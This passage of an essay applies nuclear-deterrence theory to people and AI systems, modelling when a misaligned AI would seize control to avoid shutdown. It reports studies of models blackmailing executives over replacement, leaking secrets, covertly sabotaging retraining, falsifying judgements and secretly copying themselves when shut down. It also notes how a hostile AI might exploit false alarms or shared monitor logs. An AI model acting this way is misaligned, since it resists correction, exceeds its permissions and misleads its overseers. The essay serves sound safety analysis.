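| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
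| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | Safest |

Europe before 1914 came close to the top-left box. Its leaders believed that whoever moved first could win quickly, so each had a reason to hurry. Jervis wrote that if they had known how strongly trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Two countries that keep their missiles on submarines are closer to the bottom-right box. Those missiles are of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines, so each country can add more missiles without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

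People and AI systems would probably start in the top row. An off-switch protects people, but it also threatens any system with unfinished work. A system might copy itself to another machine only to survive a shutdown, but people would reasonably see this as an escape, since the same copy could help in an attack. It is less clear which column applies. Attack probably has the advantage in the first hours of a conflict over computer networks, and defence may gain it later, once the attacker has to build things.

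Knowing that one's forces are vulnerable can increase the pressure to strike first. Jervis thought that, for this reason, the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how exposed their bombers and missiles were. AI systems that learn from this literature during training would understand this pressure from the start.

### An AI system that expects a shutdown

AI developers routinely replace their models, whereas neither superpower in the Cold War planned to destroy the other as a matter of routine. A misaligned system that expects people to shut it down, retrain it or replace it may therefore have to act before they do or lose the chance.

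In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov puts this choice into a simple model. An AI system earns a reward r in each step of time for carrying on with its work. It values later rewards less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step it has to wait. In each step there is also a probability p that people will shut it down for good. If it stays peaceful, it can expect

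r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The system can instead pay a one-off cost C to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. It earns nothing in the step when it attacks, so this is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, staying peaceful is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, so the system should attack if C is below 48.75. If each step is a week, a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step compounds to about 41 per cent a year. With no risk of shutdown, peace would be worth 100, slightly more than the 99 from a takeover with C = 0.

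In this model, a more patient system is more dangerous. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk per step, a system should attack only if its loss from attacking is less than about 3.7. With γ = 0.5, it should not attack even if the risk is 50 per cent and attacking involves no loss, because it gives little weight to the future an attack would secure.

Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. That rules out deterrence as nuclear strategists understand it, because people cannot influence the system by raising the risk that its attack will fail. He also assumes that waiting does not improve the system's position, so it attacks immediately or never. The model therefore excludes the kind of system Bostrom described, which hides until it is strong enough to win.

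### How one threat can deter or provoke

Saklakov's paper does not include a chance that the attack fails, but one is easy to add. Let s be the system's chance of success, let C be zero, and let a failed attack be worth nothing, because people then shut the system down. The expected value of an attack is then 99s, so the system does better by attacking if s is greater than the value of peace divided by 99.

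In the last column of the table, people can also impose an extra loss of 100 on a system whose attack fails. They might do this by retraining it to work against its old goals, if it would consider that worse than a shutdown.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of staying peaceful | Chance of success above which attack pays | The same, if failure costs an extra 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% | 96% |
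| 1% | 50 | 51% | 76% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% | 55% |
| 100% (certain shutdown) | 1 | 1% | 51% |

Suppose a system faces a 0.1 per cent risk of shutdown per step and has a 60 per cent chance of seizing control if it tries. It would need a 92 per cent chance for an attack to be worthwhile, so it does not attack. People then fit a better off-switch, which cuts the system's chance of success to 30 per cent. If they use the new switch as rarely as the old one, the system is even further from attacking. But if the switch is so convenient that they use it more often, and the risk of shutdown rises to 10 per cent per step, the system needs only a 9 per cent chance of success, and it attacks.

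The same off-switch can therefore deter an attack if the system expects people to use it mainly in response to one, or provoke an attack if the system expects them to use it anyway. Schelling's rule that the threatened party must believe good behaviour will spare it rests on the same reasoning.

Extra punishment helps most when peace is insecure. It can help deter even a system that is certain to be shut down, provided the system would find the punishment worse than shutdown. But if the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, cutting it to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of success needed to justify a first strike from 51 to 92 per cent, while the punishment raises it only to 76 per cent. Making peace safer may also be easier than finding a punishment that an AI system fears more than shutdown.

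### Models that learn they will be replaced

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 existing models behave when they face replacement. Each model managed email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. Nobody told it to use this information, but it could send emails without asking permission.

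In one version, the model had instructions to serve American interests, and its replacement would have opposite goals. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and according to the emails, the replacement would have exactly the same priorities and perform better. The table shows how often some of the models used blackmail in 100 runs of each version.

| Model | Replacement with opposite goals | Replacement with the same goals |
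|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

A control version had no conflict over goals and included emails promising that the model would not be replaced. No model blackmailed anyone in this version, although the executive's secret was just as available. The comparison is therefore the study's best evidence that the prospect of replacement can cause blackmail.

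GPT-4.1 stopped resisting once no goal was at stake, as a system that cares only about its assigned goal would, but Claude Opus 4 kept resisting. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the claim that their successor would have the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a wish to survive and how much came from bad reasoning or suspicion of the scenario.

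Even when their jobs were secure, the models sometimes acted against the firm if its goals conflicted with theirs. In a separate scenario, emails guaranteed that the model would keep its job, but the firm was abandoning the goal the model was instructed to pursue. Every model leaked secret documents to a supposed competitor, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They used an AI auditor to run simulated jobs, usually 20 times per model. Two of their four main cases concern retraining, but none is about a model's own replacement.

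In the first, a model working as a research agent had to help train away another model's ability to object to how developers treated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with this training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The other ten models never secretly interfered in 200 runs, although many openly blocked or altered the work without permission.

In the second case, models had to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. When the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that a "yes" would be penalised, its error rate fell to 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74 and 3 per cent. These models were willing to falsify a record to protect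 values they approved of in a future model.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a shutdown case, but don't say how often the behavior occurred. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, Gemini copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When told to remove the backup, Gemini secretly made another. This is the ambiguity in Jervis's top row, because a backup that protects an AI system from its operator looks just like preparation for acting against the operator.

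### What the scenarios can show

Critics can fairly object that the researchers went looking for bad behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Aengus Lynch, who worked on both studies, as saying that the team tried hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. They had also closed off the harmless options by writing into the scenario that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. A rate of 96 per cent in such a scenario is therefore very weak evidence of how often a deployed model would resort to blackmail.

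The scenario may be contrived, but prompts designed for Claude also produced the behaviour in other companies' models, which surprised Lynch.

Models might also be playing a role in what they recognise as a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This suggests that tests may understate the problem, though what a model writes may not be what it believes. Test awareness may also explain some of the later improvement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on the problem since the first study. Lynch and colleagues report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but add that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness raised its blackmail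 rate from 0 to about 7 per cent.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a broader objection. It accepts that some leading models already resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this shows that future systems will resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models learned partway through a series of questions that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Some found ways to continue, but the paper argues that most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

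That is a good reason not to infer a coming war from a blackmail rate. The experiments do support the narrower claim that the prospect of replacement or retraining can be enough to turn some AI models against the people they work for. They do not show that an AI would weigh its chance of success as the system in Saklakov's model does. An AI that acted on a poor estimate of its chances could attack when, according to the table, it should wait.

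### Why people might strike first

People also have a reason to act early, because they lose little by shutting down a system that cannot yet resist. Even a small chance that the system is hostile may therefore justify shutting it down, especially if they expect it to grow stronger.

In Saklakov's game, people either trust the system or try to shut it down first, and peace can last only if the system would be worse off if it fought people who trusted it. People may not be able to tell whether that is true because, as Saklakov points out, checking a complex system's incentives could take an impractical amount of computation.

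Saklakov keeps the risk of shutdown fixed, but notes that a system expecting an imminent attack would have more reason to fight. If the risk can change, the result is something like the spiral Schelling was looking for. Suppose there are many misaligned systems, their chances of attacking successfully are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and failure carries no extra punishment. At a shutdown risk of 0.1 per cent per step, about 8 per cent of them would attack. If people responded by raising the risk to 1 per cent, 49 per cent would attack, and at 10 per cent, 91 per cent would. None of the systems has to panic for this to happen, because people's reaction to each attack gives more systems a reason to attack.

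A sudden shutdown of every system would avoid this spiral if it worked completely. Half-measures are more dangerous, and the worst policy in this model is to let a capable system know that people will probably shut it down soon while it still has the access it needs to resist. Removing that access first would lower its chance of resisting successfully before it had a reason to try.

Secrecy is a tempting alternative, but if people regularly shut systems down without warning, any system aware of this has to act as though it could be shut down on any day.

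### Making peace safer

Schelling wanted Soviet submarines to be safe, and more generally, he thought each side should help relieve the other's fear of attack. He compared the problem to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. He also praised the idea behind President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection, which would have let the Soviet Union see for itself that the United States was not preparing to attack. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argues that working with an enemy in this way can improve a country's own military position.

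People cannot honestly assure an AI system that they have no plans to replace it, since developers replace models all the time. But they can make replacement less harmful to the system. Jervis gives the example of a proposed guarantee for white residents of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, who were deciding whether to emigrate. It would have promised them fair payment for their property even if they left late, so fewer would feel they had to leave before others did, and more might stay.

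For an AI system, a similar guarantee might mean storing its weights instead of deleting them, letting it finish certain work, or running it again later. Suppose a system that accepts retirement peacefully receives 50 units of value, half of what it could expect from running forever undisturbed, and a system that attacks and fails receives nothing. At a 10 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the chance of success needed to justify an attack rises from 9 to 55 per cent. The extra punishment of 100 produces the same increase, but the guarantee gives the system no new reason to fear people. Legal rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose could make the guarantee easier to believe.

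A serious problem is that an AI system might not believe a guarantee of survival, since some models in Anthropic's study doubted even a plain statement about their successor. A system might also want something that no developer would agree to. Models in the study leaked information even when they faced no threat of replacement, which suggests that guaranteeing a system's survival would do little to change its behavior if it mainly cares about a goal its developers oppose.

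Giving models an authorised way to refuse may help with some of these conflicts. When Lynch and colleagues let their judges decline to answer, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong answers fell from 86 to 4 per cent and Opus 4.8's from 74 to 17 per cent. The Claude models mostly declined and never gave the correct answer, so the researchers did not get the judgement they had asked for, but they would at least have known it was missing.

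Reassurance also gives a hostile system time to grow stronger. If its chance of success is 60 per cent and it will attack only if that chance is at least 92 per cent, it will hold back this year but may reach the threshold next year. People would have to keep its chance of success low, perhaps by limiting its access to weapons, money and spare computers, while they made peace more attractive. These limits are less provocative than making the system easier to switch off, because they make an attack harder without making a peaceful system's future less secure.

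People's own resilience could reassure an AI system too. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. As an island, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, claimed a right to interfere in other states at the first sign of trouble. People with food reserves who could survive the loss of a power grid would be in something like Britain's position. They could investigate a suspicious AI system before shutting it down, so a harmless system would have less reason to fear them.

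## False alarms and war by accident

A conflict could also start by accident if one side mistook an ordinary failure for an attack by the other. Nuclear warning systems have reported nonexistent attacks several times, and each time people found the mistake before anyone launched a weapon.

### Four nuclear alarms

Around 1980, the United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars, which tracked the missiles themselves. When a sensor picked up something odd, duty officers at four command posts conferred to decide what it was. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the next stage, which brought in the most senior commanders.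 No alarm had ever reached the last stage, which would have brought in the president.

The most frightening of the four came on 9 November 1979. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got onto the live displays. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 missiles were coming. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems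 had seen no launches. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story, and his numbers differ from the 1,400 shown on the screens.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The apparent cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent out a blank attack report to test its lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Within minutes, officers concluded that the data were false because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later, engineers trying to reproduce the fault caused another false alarm, and the crews started their engines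 again.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the repairs. NORAD spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software and stopped using blank attack reports to check its communication lines.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. It had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* adds that he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, and that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff.

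The last alarm came after the Cold War, in January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the operators. Within minutes, they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and some Western writers have called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees in an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and says that standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian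 soil before retaliating.

Both American alarms ended because officers could check the faulty display against independent sensors. Petrov had less information and relied more on judgement. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the same fault during a crisis, or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test, might have led officials to take more dangerous action than starting engines. US-Soviet relations were already difficult in November 1979, and Petrov's alarm came about three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. But neither alarm came during a direct military confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so they are limited evidence of how officials would react in one.

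### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking in a given week, and people have a detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks. The detector also goes off by mistake in 0.1 per cent of weeks without an attack. Over 10,000 weeks, people should expect about one attack and ten false alarms. Even with a detector this accurate, an alarm would mean a real attack only about 9 per cent of the time.

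NORAD's system produced four serious false alarms in 18 months, or about one every 20 weeks. If a detector of AI attacks gave false alarms that often, only about one alarm in 500 would signal a real attack.

The American practice of checking satellite warnings against radar suggests a remedy for false alarms, which is to act only when two detectors agree. The table assumes that each detector is as good as the one described above.

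| Arrangement | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of at least one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9% | 41% |
| Two detectors must agree, and their mistakes are independent | 99% | 0.05% |
| Two detectors must agree, but one in ten mistakes fools both | 47% | 5% |

Adding a second detector lowers the share of attacks caught only slightly, to about 90 per cent, but it has to be independent of the first. A satellite and a radar respond to different physical signals. Two programs that look for a rogue AI, however, might read the same logs over the same network, so a faulty update, or an AI system that controlled the network, could make both give the wrong result.

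One alarm would rarely justify drastic action. Suppose a blackout would kill 5 per cent of people and have an even chance of stopping the system. By the earlier calculation, people should order it only if the system would otherwise have at least a roughly 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time would not quite meet that threshold, even if every real attack would kill everyone, but it would easily justify disconnecting one data centre for an hour.

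These results depend heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the weekly chance were 1 in 100, the same alarm would be correct about 91 per cent of the time. Sagan's worry about crises applies here, because a chip is no less likely to fail and cause a false alarm during a crisis, but officials then have better reason to believe the alarm. Nuclear planners could at least base their estimates on decades without an attack. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems, so two officials could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten about how likely the same alarm is to be real.

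Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me." Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had handled the false data so well could have recognised a real attack just after it. A hostile AI system could exploit this by setting off a few false alarms before an attack.

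### Seven days in November

In November 2026, several large computer systems failed within a week. Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on 16 November. On 17 November, Apple and Marriott had outages, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified information.

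The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. People still worried about AI, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the outages set off panic buying.

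AI did contribute indirectly to at least one failure. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to patch them. The director of national intelligence said some NSA systems had not come back up after this patching. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than people can fix them without rushing, there will be more outages like this. False alarms about AI would then become more common for reasons unrelated to any hostile system.

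The month's news also included a real attack. A person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system, and it was not clear who was responsible. An official trying to work out whether an AI system had begun an attack would have had to distinguish that breach from the bugs, defects and botched repairs reported that month.

### An attack with no name on it

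Sometimes the attack is real but nobody knows who is behind it. RAND simulated this in its Robot Insurgency exercise, which it ran four times in 2025 with current and former officials and policy analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. Each two-hour session began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way in other countries. The players learned only in the second half, set a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

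The players found that the best response to one attacker ruled out the best response to another. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could therefore have set the United States against the country whose help it most needed. Players also said they would respond more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

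They asked for a way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked deliberately or by accident, and for a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure better and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The exercise is limited as evidence about false alarms because the attack was real from the start and had killed people, so the players could never discover that nothing was wrong. In two of the runs, however, they discussed how the public would react, which could be a danger in either a real attack or a false alarm. Some thought civilians might be asked to destroy machines that could pose a threat. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck the systems people needed to end the crisis.

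### Interference that looks like hostility

AI systems can misread events too. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software in a new programming language, but named a different language for each copy. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

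Every model tested quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing it. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down the others' work. Some disguised their own programs as a rival's, which would have made it harder to tell who had done what.

Some agents later realised that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies in the shared files and asked for a human to step in. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not end at all. But agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, which worked because they could give the accounts back. In a conflict with people, the first move might be harder to undo.

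The agents correctly recognised that something was interfering with their work but misjudged the cause. The same mistake could easily arise between people and an AI system. To a system running in a data centre, a power failure, a security repair, the start of retraining and a deliberate shutdown may all look alike. In each case, copies of the system may stop answering, passwords may stop working and programs may end without warning. RAND's players considered some steps safe no matter who was responsible, but even those could look threatening to a harmless system in one of the data centres they isolated.

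The danger of a false alarm depends on how well the system reasons about rare events. In Saklakov's model, a system facing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step should attack only if it has at least a 51 per cent chance of success. Suppose it sees signs that people are about to shut it down for good, and a shutdown follows such signs 9 per cent of the time. The threshold falls only slightly, to 46 per cent, so most systems should still not attack. But if the system notices that such signs precede 95 per cent of real shutdowns, and wrongly concludes that it has a 95 per cent chance of being shut down, the threshold falls to between 3 and 4 per cent. It might then attack with almost no chance of success. People often make this error, and Anthropic's agents were quick to assume the worst.

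Copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave part of a project the same name. Thirty copies might all misjudge a doubtful alarm, whereas thirty human officers would probably disagree about it, and one of them might recognize it as false, as Petrov did.

Even if one copy of an AI knew that an alarm was false, the others might not listen. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong option, and the facts needed to choose correctly were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The choices were about matters such as hiring and buying property, not war, but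 a false alarm poses the same problem when only one agent has seen the maintenance notice that explains it.

### One side's alarm sets off the other's

Each side's precautions can look like an attack to the other. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off, raise their own alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule this out and said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

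An accidental conflict between people and an AI system might start with an outage like those of November 2026. The cause may be a software update, but officials suspect an attack and disconnect some data centres as a precaution. An AI system loses contact with half its copies, takes this for the start of a shutdown and copies itself to machines elsewhere. Monitors detect the copying, which looks to the officials like proof of an attack, although both sides have acted defensively.

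An independent second detector would not help at this stage, because the copying is real and the detector would only confirm it. Someone has to be able to ask the other side what it is doing and have some reason to believe the answer.

### Asking before acting

Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some missile tests. The National Security Archive has published a 1976 agreement on urgent messages called NUCFLASH. A 1988 agreement required notice of every long-range missile launch. People and AI systems have far fewer arrangements of this kind.

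| Between nuclear rivals | Between people and AI systems |
|---|---|
| A direct line between the two governments | People can write to any model they run, but have no agreed way to reach a copy that has escaped |
| Advance notice of missile launches | A developer can tell a model about maintenance or retraining, but need not |
| Special messages for nuclear incidents | No agreed signal for "this is a fault, not an attack" |
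| Leaders who could order their forces to stand down | Perhaps nobody who could answer for every copy, or for every government and company |

Talking to an AI system is easy in one respect, because models already read and write human languages. Anthropic's agents arranged a truce using only a shared file. But RAND's players faced agents that did not reply, and some players pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised the telephone and data networks that people would use to coordinate with one another.

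Trust is the harder problem, because developers routinely deceive models to test them, using fictional companies, invented emails and false news that the model will be replaced. A model that has learned this has little reason to believe a message saying that a shutdown is only maintenance. Developers could reserve one channel for true messages, perhaps by signing real maintenance notices with a cryptographic key that they never use in tests. A single dishonest use could destroy the model's trust in that channel. People would have similar trouble believing the system, since a hostile system would also say that it was only making a backup.

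Communication channels existed in the nuclear case but sometimes failed. Norway's notice never reached the radar operators. After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." In its reply, the US government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Shulman thought gratuitously insulting, and Moscow answered that it was not satisfied. If an AI system asked why half its copies had vanished, its developers would need to have an accurate answer ready and send it quickly.

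### What automatic retaliation adds

An automatic trigger leaves no chance to check whether an alarm is real. If a machine retaliated whenever the single detector in the example went off, it would have a 41 per cent chance of doing so by mistake within ten years, compared with a 5 per cent chance of a real attack in that time. It would therefore be about eight times as likely to start a war by mistake as to respond to a real attack.

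American officials had a version of this argument in 1979, when planners added an option to launch missiles before an incoming attack landed. William Odom, the White House aide who later woke Brzezinski, objected in a memo that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, according to the National Security Archive (2019). He added that the American missiles would be aimed at empty Soviet silos. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, thought the new option weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was real.

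Having people review alarms before retaliating weakens deterrence, but perhaps not by much. Suppose reviewers reject 99 of every 100 false alarms but also mistakenly reject a fifth of the real ones. The chance of retaliating by accident within ten years falls from 41 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, while the chance of retaliating after a real attack falls from 95 to 76 per cent. In Tan's calculation, with an even chance of disarming people, D = 100 and I = 1, the prize needed to justify an attack drops from 97 to 78. Review is therefore very worthwhile if the reviewers have time to do it properly. Defences that still function weeks after an attack give them that time, which is another reason to prefer such defences.

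Where people do rely on a machine, the risk of a false alarm depends heavily on the trigger. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly required several conditions at once, including lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but an AI attack may have no such distinctive sign. The asteroid base in the forum proposal would watch for the lights going out, which a solar storm or a failing power grid could also cause. Dead man's switches that respond to unusual deaths have the same weakness, since any trigger sensitive enough to detect an engineered disease that looks natural might also go off in a natural epidemic.
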